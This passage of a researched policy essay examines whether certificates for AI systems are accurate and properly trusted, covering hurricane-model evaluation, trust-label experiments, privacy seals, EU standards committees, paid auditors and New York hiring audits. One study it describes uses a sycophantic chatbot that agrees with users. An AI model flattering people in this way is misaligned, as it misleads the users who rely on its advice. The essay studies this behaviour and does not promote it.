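The baseline partly corrects for the case-mix problem. In a season of easy storms, the forecasters' errors shrink, but so do the baseline's, so the forecasters get less credit. From 1990 to 2009, the baseline's errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variation in official errors for one-day track forecasts, but only 23% for five-day forecasts.

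Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first tested its cyclone model on past storms from 2023 and 2024. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Because this test used old data, it could have made the model look better than it was. But the National Hurricane Center began using the model during the 2025 season, on storms whose outcomes could not have been in the training data. In DeepMind's charts, the average error for three-day forecasts is around 100 kilometres across 2023 to 2025, so the model seems to have done about as well on live storms as on old ones.

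The center's own figures support this. In 2025, the model slightly outperformed the official forecasts in the Atlantic up to three days ahead, and it excelled in the eastern Pacific from two to five days ahead. It did even better in 2026. The meteorologist Michael Lowry, in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), reports that up to 6 September its five-day track errors were as much as 30% lower than the center's. In October, it correctly predicted that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models initially pointed towards Louisiana, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026).

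The assessors were not entirely independent. John Cangialosi, first author of the center's report, and James Franklin, who supplied Lowry's figures, also co-authored DeepMind's paper. However, the center publishes its forecast errors back to 1970, and it would be hard to falsify where a hurricane made landfall.

A model that scores well on one quality can score badly on another. In 2025, a European AI model predicted storm tracks about as well as DeepMind's, but Lowry calls it "absolutely atrocious" at predicting storm strength, where it did worse than a forecast based on historical averages. Anyone who had seen only the track scores would have been badly misled about how much damage to expect. Its developers have since written a correction that cut the strength errors by a factor of three when they applied it to the 2025 storms.

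Average error also doesn't measure how consistent successive forecasts are. Before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the lowest track errors, but its forecasts jumped back and forth while the center's moved steadily east. An official who has to order an evacuation may prefer a slightly worse forecast that doesn't change every six hours. Dan Brown, who runs the center's forecasting operations, told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" between runs, and that specialists have to judge which ones to believe and how to blend them (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). The center now compares its forecasts with the models' on consistency as well as accuracy.

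Hurricane forecasts have clear outcomes, frequent feedback and a fairly stable task. Other uses of AI often lack at least one of these.

| | Is the outcome clear? | How soon does feedback come? | Is the task stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hurricane tracks** | Yes, the storm goes somewhere | Within five days, hundreds of times a season | Yes |
| **Chest X-rays** | Usually, after a biopsy or a later scan | Often after months | Mostly, until the scanner or the patients change |
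| **Police face searches** | Only if the police identify the person | Sometimes never | Picture quality varies widely |
| **Sorting CVs** | Not for rejected applicants | Years, if at all | It changes with the job |
| **General-purpose chatbots** | Only for some questions | Patchy | No |

Like hurricane forecasting, diesel emissions testing has a clear outcome and a stable task, and testers can measure a car's exhaust in minutes. It failed because the test differed from normal driving in ways a car's computer could recognise. A hurricane model has no separate test to recognise, because the forecasting center scores the same forecasts it uses. Where the outcome is clear, certifiers could do the same by scoring a random sample of an AI system's ordinary work.

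### What would settle the matter

The most useful evidence would be published comparisons of certified and in-use error rates for many AI products. ICCT (2014) did something similar for diesel cars, combining road measurements of 15 vehicles over 97 trips, which totalled more than 140 hours and 6,400 kilometres. Most of the European data came from organisations that were already helping the European Commission design a road test. Hospitals could pool their data in a similar way.

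For each X-ray program, independent researchers would draw random scans from ordinary use, establish the right answers and count the errors. The version, the threshold and the definition of an error would have to match those on the certificate. To distinguish a 2% error rate from a 4% one, they would typically need about 1,100 scans from the test and as many from use. They should include every certified program or choose programs at random, because makers would volunteer the ones that did well. They should also report results for each type of patient, to show whether any gap between test and use came from a different mix of patients or from the program doing worse on the same kind of patient.

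The results could support certification for some purposes and not for others. Suppose three programs have certified error rates of 2%, 3% and 4%, but their rates in use are 6%, 9% and 12%. The certificates understate the error rates by a factor of three but rank the programs correctly, so hospitals can still use them to buy the best one. That would be enough to answer Akerlof's worry about lemons, but not for a hospital that let the first program clear patients on its own because it believed the 2%. If the rates in use were instead 9%, 6% and 8%, buyers who relied on the certificates would choose the worst program.

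Few such comparisons exist outside weather forecasting. The AI Act will eventually require providers of high-risk systems to collect much of the necessary data, but not to publish it. In the meantime, a hospital can make its own small comparison by having a new program read scans for a few months without showing doctors the results, then checking how often the program was right.

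## Do certificates give people the right amount of trust?

A large hospital can count a new X-ray program's mistakes before it shows doctors the results. Patients, and clinics with few scans, can't do this and will see a certificate at most. Ideally, certificates would lead people to trust good programs more than bad ones. Supporters of certification expect something close to this, while writers who see trust as social expect people to respond mainly to whoever issued the certificate. Researchers have tested both ideas, though mostly by asking people about hypothetical systems.

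### Labels on imagined systems

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 who matched the Swiss population in age and sex. Each survey respondent chose a low-stakes use of AI, such as recommending music, and a high-stakes one, such as diagnosing an illness or screening job applicants, then rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. The researchers then introduced the Digital Trust Label, which has 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, and asked respondents to rate the same two uses again, supposing that the AI had the label.

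Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones. People also became more willing to use the AI. These effects are small to medium by statistical convention.

The design probably exaggerated them. The same people gave both ratings, and between the two ratings, the researchers asked whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision. Anyone who said yes and then left their rating unchanged would have looked inconsistent. The foundation that owns the label also paid 2,500 Swiss francs towards the survey, though it had no part in the design or analysis.

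Several interviewees noticed that the label gave no information about accuracy, and some worried that it could lead to "blind trust". Only two of the 12 understood "fair user interaction" as intended.

Comparing separate groups avoids the problem of repeated ratings. In *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026), de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues asked people to imagine applying for a job at a company that screens applicants with a computer program. Some saw a label for trustworthy AI with an explanation, and others saw no label. On a seven-point scale, the label raised trust in the program's competence by about one point in a first experiment with 128 people and by two points in a second with 232. A version of the label that listed the EU's seven requirements for trustworthy AI added roughly another half-point.

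The researchers had recruited both groups through social media and direct messages. In their third experiment, with 846 participants chosen to resemble the British population, the longer label raised trust by only about 0.8 points. The effect was about the same for programs that screened applicants as for those that recommended music.

The label also raised scores on a scale that included the statement "MyJob cares about my well-being." Hiring programs don't care about anyone, as Ryan would point out, so a certificate may lead people to credit a system with qualities no auditor could have found. People who had seen a labelled system also trusted an unlabelled one less, although all the systems were fictional and nothing suggested the unlabelled ones worked worse. A small company that has an excellent program but can't afford an audit could therefore lose trust it deserved.

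Other experiments found little or no general effect. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest any part of it. A quarter had a human adviser, and the rest had a program called FinBot. Some FinBot users read nothing about quality checks, some read that it had been certified by TÜV, a German inspection body known for checking cars, and some read that a computer-checked mathematical proof had shown it worked correctly. Such a proof could show, for example, that the program would never recommend a risky portfolio to a cautious client, whatever else the client told it.

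Average trust in FinBot was 3.16 out of 5 without any quality check, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof. People invested slightly more in the certified and proven versions, but the differences could easily be due to chance. The proof made people feel they understood the program better, although they had learned hardly anything about how it worked.

These labels may have failed because they were open about their limits. The text about the TÜV certificate warned that it did not ensure that FinBot functioned correctly. De Almeida and colleagues' label came from supposed experts in assessing trustworthiness and had no such warning. If that explains the difference, the careful wording that prevents over-trust may also give people no reason to notice the certificate.

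The issuer matters too. *In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered online study in which seals generally did not affect trust in AI, but trust did increase among people who trusted the issuing institution. This fits Knowles and Richards's theory quite well. However, researchers can't randomly assign people to trust an institution, and those who do may differ in many ways from those who don't. In the Swiss survey, 49% wanted a government to award AI labels, 37% a non-governmental organisation and only 5% a company. Most AI certificates today come from companies that the applicant pays.

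People also say certificates matter more to them than some experiments suggest. Tausch and colleagues cite surveys in which about 71% of investors who had used automated advisers called certification very important when choosing a financial adviser, but in their own experiment certification made almost no difference.

### Labels on systems that people could try

People risk nothing by telling a researcher that they trust a system, but following its advice may lose them money or, if they are doctors, harm a patient. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants discussed a real conflict in their lives with a sycophantic chatbot, one that tended to agree with them. Some saw a warning that the chatbot was sycophantic or a warning about the effects this could have. The warnings lowered stated trust by between a tenth and a fifth of a standard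 deviation, but had limited effect on how much the chatbot influenced people.

The result makes it risky to assume that a nine-point rise in stated trust, as in Switzerland, would change what people did. It concerns a warning rather than a certificate, though, and raising trust might be easier or harder than lowering it.

An experiment with 644 people came closer to real use. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, reports that participants used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Some believed the system was certified and some got a less reliable version, so the experiment included less reliable systems that participants believed were certified.

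Before anyone used the system, the certificate raised average trust from 3.19 to 3.53 and lowered vigilance from 3.87 to 3.67. After use, the certificate no longer had a direct effect on either, and the system's reliability mattered most. Certified systems that performed badly disappointed people more than uncertified ones did, which reduced their trust.

The results for reliance were more encouraging. People using the unreliable system followed correct advice more often if they thought the system was certified. But they may have accepted more advice of every kind, including wrong advice, for which the summary gives no separate result.

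| Experiment | Effect of a certificate on stated trust | Did it measure reliance? | Did it test a bad certified system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues | Up 7 to 9 points out of 100 | No, only willingness to use | No |
| Wischnewski and colleagues | None in general, but a rise among people who trusted the issuer | Not among the reported results | Not among the reported results |
| Tausch and colleagues | None | Only with imaginary money | Partly: some people read that the adviser had lost money |
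| De Almeida and colleagues | Up about 0.8 to 2.6 points on a seven-point scale | No, only intention to use | No |
| The experiment that OwnYourAI summarises | Up 0.34 points before use, with no direct effect afterwards | Yes | Yes |

The experiments suggest that a certificate can raise people's trust before they use a system, but how much depends heavily on its wording and issuer. The experiments on imagined systems could not show whether this extra trust was deserved, because those systems had no actual quality to compare it with.

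### Web privacy seals and adverse selection

Whether people should trust a certified system more also depends on which systems get certificates. In the 2000s, the best-known privacy seal for websites went unusually often to sites that didn't deserve it.

Benjamin Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* examined more than 500,000 leading websites, some of which had a seal from the company TRUSTe. Edelman assessed the sites using SiteAdvisor, whose robots checked downloads for spyware and typed single-use email addresses into forms to see if spam followed. By that measure, 5.4% of the sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) found that certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones, which would put the rate for uncertified sites below 2.7%. The difference remained when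 Edelman compared only complex commercial sites.

TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes condemned decent sites. It added that two of the four bad sites Edelman had named were no longer in its program and that a third had never been certified. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as the original post discloses. These are fair points, but TRUSTe also admitted that it would "err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy", which was much of Edelman's complaint.

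Edelman blames adverse selection, in which the people most eager to accept an offer are those the other side least wants. A well-known shop gains little from a privacy seal, but a site that secretly installs spyware could gain a lot if the certifier doesn't look closely. Lax certification gives the bad sellers in Akerlof's market for lemons the seal that was meant to distinguish them from the good ones.

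Suppose 970 of 1,000 websites are honest and 30 are dishonest. One in five honest sites applies for a seal, as do two in five dishonest ones.

| | Dishonest sites among those with a seal | Dishonest sites among those without |
|---|---|---|
| **The certifier accepts everyone** | 12 of 206 (5.8%) | 18 of 794 (2.3%) |
| **The certifier rejects three-quarters of dishonest applicants** | 3 of 197 (1.5%) | 27 of 803 (3.4%) |

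In the first row, a well-informed visitor would trust a site less for having the seal. Because dishonest sites are twice as likely to apply, the certifier has to reject more than half of the dishonest applicants before the seal is evidence of honesty. Edelman contrasts TRUSTe with a rival seal, BBBOnline, which had somewhat stricter requirements.

Nearly 95% of sites with the TRUSTe seal passed SiteAdvisor's checks, so most people who trusted a certified site probably came to no harm. The seal was still misleading, because certified sites were riskier on average than uncertified ones.

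Seals can also mislead people about what the certifier checked. Tausch and colleagues describe a 1999 study of a web seal that covered a company's business and security practices. Shoppers who saw the seal expected better products. A customer who takes an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof that an AI system is accurate would make the same mistake.

A strict performance test should reduce adverse selection, since a careless maker's X-ray program would usually fail it. An audit of documents and processes might be easier for that maker to pass. Researchers could check this by repeating Edelman's comparison for AI, testing certified and uncertified products of the same kind and counting the bad ones in each group.

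### How trust changes with experience

A certificate should have most influence on people who know nothing else about a system. A simple model shows how fast experience could take over. Imagine that each user starts out as if they had already seen the system succeed *a* times and fail *b* times. After *s* real successes and *f* real failures,

trust = (a + s) ÷ (a + b + s + f)

Statisticians use the same formula to update an estimated success rate. Suppose a seal gives a new user a = 9 and b = 1, so trust starts at 0.90. Without a seal, a = 1 and b = 1, so trust starts at 0.50. The table shows what happens if the system succeeds at its average rate.

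| Uses so far | 70% system, with seal | 70% system, no seal | 95% system, with seal | 95% system, no seal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| **10** | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| **100** | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The seal helps for the system that succeeds 95% of the time. Someone without the seal needs 16 uses to judge the system as accurately as someone with it did on the first day.

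For the 70% system, trust starts 0.20 too high with the seal and 0.20 too low without it. But the person without the seal learns faster. After *n* uses, the remaining error is the starting error multiplied by

(a + b) ÷ (a + b + n)

A user who sees the seal starts with the equivalent of ten earlier observations, while a user without it starts with two. The user with the seal therefore needs 30 uses to come within 0.05 of the true rate, compared with six without it. A seal on a mediocre system makes trust too high and slower to correct.

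A radiologist might reach 100 uses in a few days, but a patient might have two chest X-rays in ten years and never learn whether the program read them correctly. A certificate's influence on her would hardly fade, so certificates have to be more accurate for the public than for professionals who can check the results.

Liebherr and colleagues report that real people give declines in a system's reliability more weight than improvements. If every failure in the model counted double, a user of the 70% system with the seal would have trust of 0.70 after ten uses. This matches the system's reliability, but only because the seal raises trust by as much as the double-counted failures lower it. After 100 uses, trust would be 0.56 with the seal and 0.54 without it. Both users would then trust the system too little, and further use would not correct this.

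The kind of failure also affects trust. In one study that Liebherr and colleagues review, people trusted a system even more after it recovered from a small, brief lapse, but not after a serious one. A formula that only counts failures cannot reproduce this difference.

People also differ in how inclined they are to trust, as Stanton and Jensen's equation allowed, and in how they respond to labels. In the Swiss survey, trust for high-stakes uses rose by an average of 9 points, with a standard deviation of 18, so many people's trust must have changed by much more or less than the average. The same certificate could therefore correct one person's under-trust and lead another to trust too much.

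The model also can't account for disappointment. In it, a certified system always gets at least as much trust as an uncertified one with the same record. But the people who identified bacteria were more disappointed when a certified system failed, and this lowered their trust. A company that gets a certificate for a weak product might eventually do worse than if it had never applied.

### What public surveys can show

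Public trust in AI is low in many places. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 59% of Americans had little or no confidence that companies would handle AI responsibly, as did 55% of experts on AI. Greater knowledge therefore doesn't seem to remove the doubt. Papakonstantinou and colleagues also report that fewer than half of people surveyed worldwide say they trust AI systems.

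Trust in AI varies widely between countries. *See, trust, and interact* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States, in the 2025 Trust Barometer from the communications firm Edelman. A label that worked in Switzerland might therefore have quite different effects elsewhere.

None of these figures shows whether people trust AI too little or too much. A person who distrusts "AI" could be thinking of a chatbot, a hiring program or a self-driving car, and some of those systems may deserve distrust. Distrusting a company is also different from distrusting its products. An American might expect a company to misuse her data and still depend on its software all day.

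Surveys like these also can't isolate the effect of certificates. If trust rose in Europe after the first certified systems went on sale, the cause might be the certificates, better products, more practice with AI or a year without a scandal. If trust fell, certificates might still have prevented a larger fall. Researchers could learn more by following the same people over time in regions where certification begins at different times, but they would still need to know how good the systems were.

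### An experiment that would settle the question

Much of the research on trust in AI is exploratory. Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,156 articles in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* and noted that earlier reviewers had asked for long-term studies of real use. Such a study of certificates would have to vary both the label and the system's true quality, then follow people long enough to see how they adjusted.

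Trainee radiologists could do this with old scans whose correct diagnosis doctors already know, so no patient would be at risk. The researchers would give half of the trainees a program that is right 95% of the time and the other half one that is right 70% of the time. Within each half, they would tell a randomly chosen half that the program was certified, which makes four groups. They would need about 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a change in behaviour of a fifth of a standard deviation. There may not be enough trainee radiologists, so the researchers might have to choose a more common job.

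The trainees would read scans every week for several months and learn the right answers after a realistic delay. The researchers would ask them about their trust and, separately, record how often they accepted correct advice and wrong advice. Halfway through, some of the good programs would get worse. If trainees with a certified program took longer to notice, the certificate would have made them less safe, even if it had helped them at the start.

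Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) have already used parts of this design. They gave 418 people in Britain different introductions to a program that classifies skin lesions, then had each person evaluate 15 cases. This separates what people expect from what they experience. But 15 cases may be too few to see first impressions fade. In the model above, a seal worth ten observations would still carry 40% of the weight after 15 uses.

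Even a perfect experiment would not show what share of certified programs are bad. The researchers would hand out certificates at random, so certificates in their study would be unrelated to quality, whereas real ones should not be. They would have to combine their results with the real share. Suppose a certificate leads to three more correct decisions per 100 when the program is good, because people stop ignoring sound advice, and 12 fewer when it is bad. Certificates would then do more good than harm among users of certified programs only if fewer than one in five of those programs were bad.

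## Who writes the standards and oversees the certifiers?

If certificates do more good than harm only when few bad programs get them, their value depends heavily on the people who write the standards and the people who check programs against them. The public can hardly judge either group, because both do most of their work in closed committees and confidential audits.

### Inside the European committee

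CEN and CENELEC set up their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Experts join through national standards bodies and draft standards by consensus in working groups. When a draft is ready, the committee opens it to public enquiry, and anyone can comment through a national body. The national bodies then vote. If the standard passes, the Commission decides whether to give it legal force as a harmonised standard.

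| | Helps to write the text | Votes on adoption | Sees working documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experts from companies, universities and elsewhere** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **National standards bodies** | Through their experts | Yes | Yes |
| **EU-funded groups for consumers, workers, small firms and the environment** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **European Commission** | No, but it comments | No | Yes |
| **Everyone else** | No | No | Only the draft at public enquiry |

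A company pays for the time its employees spend on standards committees, but a charity has to find the money elsewhere. The EU gives grants to four groups. According to the European Commission, these average €1.65 million a year for small businesses, €1.37 million for consumers, €833,000 for environmental groups and €366,000 for trade unions. The total of about €4.2 million a year covers their work on all standards, not only those for AI.

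Groups representing small businesses, workers and consumers have some influence. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and the trade unions chair a task group on inclusiveness. The consumer organisation has experts in every working group.

Industry still has a large presence, though people disagree about how large. Euronews (2025) reported a count by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. Of 143 committee members, 54 came from companies and 24 from consultancies, together 55%. Microsoft and IBM had four members each, and civil society made up 9% of the total. The Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

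Both could be right. If the 24 consultants counted as independents, the companies' share would fall to 38%. But an independent consultant may have AI companies as clients, and Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to name those clients. Outsiders can't easily determine who is right, because the questionnaire's results are on an online platform that requires a login.

Headcounts are a crude measure of influence. An expert whose employer pays her to attend every meeting will probably shape the text more than three volunteers who each come twice a year. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) asked the committee to have a small group of "already-active experts" finish six of the most delayed drafts before the drafts went to the working groups for final comments. That may well have been the quickest way to finish, but it favoured people who could already afford to be active.

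The EU's law on standards, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), lists "independence from special interests" among its founding principles. The Commission defends industry's involvement on the grounds that the work needs its expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. This is a reasonable argument, since a committee without AI developers might write tests that nobody could run. But the public's need to know who sits on a committee grows with the committee's need for members with a stake in the standards.

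### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, make consultants declare their clients, and improve the balance of interests. The Commission already applies similar rules to the expert groups that advise it on new laws.

The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC tell participants to keep working documents inside the organisations. When participants pass on information from outside the official minutes, the bodies' code of conduct forbids them to reveal who else took part, or who those people work for, without their consent. The Commission said it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. Some of its officials can log in to the committee's platform, but it shows only the national body that appointed each expert.

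The Commission also rejected the comparison with its expert groups. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and such a rule would exclude every company that makes AI systems. This is a good argument against copying that rule, but not against the committee publishing a list of names and employers. The Commission said only that someone would have to assess how such a list would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

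The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026 and announced the result two days later. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises the decision. Anjinho found no maladministration. The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. She still stressed the importance of transparency and suggested ways the Commission could encourage the standards bodies to be more open.

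An ombudsman can't order the Commission to act, and the Commission says the internal procedures of CEN and CENELEC are for those bodies to decide. Unless legislators step in, any change will therefore depend on the ombudsman persuading the Commission to persuade CEN and CENELEC.

Some evidence supports the finding about substantive review. In February 2025, about a dozen officials checked all the draft AI standards and found problems with their level of detail, scope and fit with each other. The Commission also ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, which many companies would have liked it to accept, could not serve as the AI Act's standard for quality management.

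### Who may read the standards

Standards bodies earn money by selling standards, so people have often had to pay to read rules that affect them. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards are part of EU law. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, brought a case against the European Commission, and in March 2024 the court ruled that an overriding public interest requires the Commission to disclose these standards on request.

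The Commission holds that this right begins only when a standard's reference appears in the Official Journal. The reference for EN 18286 was published there in October 2026, but the other AI standards are still drafts and their references have not been published. The Commission also argues that it must refuse requests for minutes and agendas because releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. European Ombudsman Anjinho pointed out in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants.

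The argument over finished standards is now mostly about the terms of access. CEN and CENELEC (2025) accept free reading access but want to keep their copyright. At a hearing in March 2026, Guillaume Roty, a Commission official, said the Court's position was that standards should be "public, free, and accessible" (EESC, 2026). Free access would let a rejected job applicant read what the maker of a CV-sorting program had to test, but she still couldn't find out who had argued for a weaker test or why they won.

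### Engineers and questions of value

Secrecy would matter less if the committees decided only technical questions. The EU's system is based on the assumption that they do, with legislators choosing the aims and engineers the methods. Since 1985, EU product laws have set "essential requirements", such as the safety of a toy, and left the technical details to standards.

The AI Act strains this division because it also protects fundamental rights. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) argued that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret such rights. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged that including fundamental rights in product safety law might look like a new challenge for standards writers.

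Even a choice of metric can settle a question of value. Suppose the X-ray program reads scans from 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have a tumour, and its maker can choose between two settings.

| | Missed tumours | Healthy patients flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cautious setting** | 5 | 900 | 91% |
| **Strict setting** | 10 | 300 | 97% |

A committee that required 95% accuracy would forbid the cautious setting and allow the strict one. As a result, five more patients would have a missed tumour, and 600 fewer would have unnecessary further tests. People would disagree about whether to accept that trade-off, but the phrase "95% accuracy" doesn't show that the committee has made it. The Act's requirement for "an appropriate level of accuracy" doesn't settle whether the trade-off is acceptable either.

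Defenders of the system can point to two checks. The Commission reviews each standard against the law, and its criteria include clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. The European Parliament and member states can also object formally after the Commission has approved a standard. Many of the committee's decisions are technical, such as what a log file should record so that an investigator can reconstruct an error. If the committee left the accuracy level open, the provider would choose it, and the provider has more to gain from a lenient figure than the committee as a whole does.

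These are good reasons to have a committee, but they don't make its choices technical. A reviewer can check whether a test is clear and reproducible without being able to show that missing ten tumours is acceptable. The committee could at least publish its choice in terms patients understand, along with the alternatives it rejected. A body that answers to voters, such as a health ministry, could then set the figure, and engineers would work out how to test for it.

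The Commission can also write "common specifications" itself when it finds harmonised standards inadequate. A public institution would then do the work, but the process would not necessarily be open. *Common Specifications*, by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), calls for clearer safeguards on transparency, inclusiveness and legitimacy in this process too.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new law on standardisation. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), it aims to cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four, with clearer deadlines, more participation by smaller firms and contributions from other standards organisations. Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026) also lists new transparency and inclusivity requirements. In SBS's *Joint position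 paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), small-business groups welcome the aims but ask for stronger representation. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text, and they will have to reconcile faster drafting with wider participation, because consulting more people usually takes longer.

### When the client pays the auditor

A lenient certifier can issue bad certificates even when the standard is good. Suppose an audit costs €10,000 and the two yearly follow-ups cost €5,000 each. A certifier that refuses a certificate loses the €10,000 in follow-up fees, and other applicants may hear of the refusal and go elsewhere. If it passes a weak product, the harm may come years later, or nobody may trace it to the audit.

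Certifiers have reasons to be strict. A scandal could ruin a firm that depends on its reputation, and an accreditation body can withdraw the firm's accreditation. ISO/IEC's ban on advising audit clients also helps, but those clients still pay the certifier for the audit, and accreditation bodies charge the certifiers they supervise.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that shows how much payment can matter in pollution audits. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements.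 These auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories then reduced their pollution.

A scheme for AI could copy this by having every applicant pay into a fund, whose administrator would choose the auditor. This would work best where a second auditor could repeat the test, such as a test of how accurately a system reads X-rays. Two auditors of a management system may honestly disagree about whether a company's risk policy is adequate, so a lenient auditor would be harder to catch.

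### New York's hiring audits

New York City has required independent audits of some hiring software since July 2023. Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Fines start at $500 and rise to $1,500 for repeated violations.

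The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex and ethnic group, and for combinations of the two:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

If a tool passes 40% of men and 28% of women, the ratio for women is 0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 0.70. American agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, though other anti-discrimination laws would still apply. The ratio also does not show whether the tool picks people who do the job well.

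For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The 373 employers without a published audit did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software. Others could argue that a human made the real decision, so the law didn't apply. An employer with bad results might also decide that publishing them was riskier than paying a fine. Wright and colleagues used the term "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell these cases apart.

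New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of its work, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*. The department had relied mainly on complaints and received two in two years. Applicants are unlikely to complain about software they don't know an employer is using, and the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about such software. The department had examined 32 companies and found one violation. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

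New York tried to prevent conflicts of interest by barring auditors who had built the tool or held a financial stake in the employer or vendor. Those rules matter little if an employer can skip the audit and expect nobody to notice. A city would need a list of the employers that use such tools before it could tell how many were complying.

### Britain's plan for the auditors

The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, addresses the quality of the auditors themselves. "Assurance" means measuring and evaluating AI systems and communicating whether they can be trusted, and Britain had an estimated 524 firms selling it. The roadmap identifies several problems in this market. Customers can't easily tell good assurance from bad, and too few people have the right mix of technical, legal and ethical skills. Assurance firms often can't get the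 information they need about a system because its developer wants to protect trade secrets or security. Testing methods also have to improve as AI changes.

The government compared three ways to raise quality:

- **Certifying people.** Individual auditors would have to show that they had the necessary skills and follow a code of ethics.
- **Certifying processes.** A scheme would check the methods that auditors use.
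- **Accrediting firms.** A body such as UKAS would check whether an assurance company was competent.

The government judged that certifying the people who audit AI was the most promising place to start, because process certification and accreditation both need agreed standards for what a good AI audit involves, and these were still immature. It planned to bring together a consortium of professional bodies and others to write a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and guidance on what information auditors need. A professional certification scheme could follow. The government also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with applications opening in spring 2026.

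This order makes sense because CDEI found that certification tends to come late. Professional certification could also give auditors a personal reason to be honest. An auditor who could lose her own licence for signing a false report risks more than one whose employer would only lose a client. But her employer would still depend on the client's fee, and as long as the scheme is voluntary, an auditor who leaves it can keep working. Access to information may matter even more, because even a skilled and honest auditor can't find a fault in data she isn't allowed to see.

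### Refusals, withdrawals and penalties

Knowles and Richards think the public's trust depends partly on seeing authorities act. If they are right, certifiers and regulators need to publish what they do. Certifiers keep their findings confidential, so a buyer sees which companies passed but never learns how many failed, or whether a certified company had already failed with a stricter certifier.

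A public register could list every application, refusal, suspension and withdrawal, with short reasons. Companies would object that a refusal might ruin a small firm that later fixed the problem. The register could allow time for an appeal and show the later pass beside the earlier failure. It should also count applications that companies withdrew during an audit, since otherwise a company that expected to fail could drop out without any public record.

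The number of refusals alone doesn't show whether a certifier is strict. Suppose two certifiers each receive 200 applications, and one refuses 4 while the other refuses 40. The first may be lenient, or it may have better applicants. An independent laboratory could find out by retesting 100 certified products from each. If 12 of the first certifier's products failed and 2 of the second's, the first would need to explain the difference. If 2 failed in each group, its low refusal rate would be no cause for concern.

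Regulators should publish their penalties with enough detail for others to learn from them, including the company, the fault, the fine and whether the company fixed the problem. They should also report how many systems they inspected. If the regulator chose the systems at random, ten fines from 20 inspections suggest a much more common problem than ten from 2,000. New York City could begin by publishing what it decided, and why, for each of the 17 potential violations that the comptroller's staff found.
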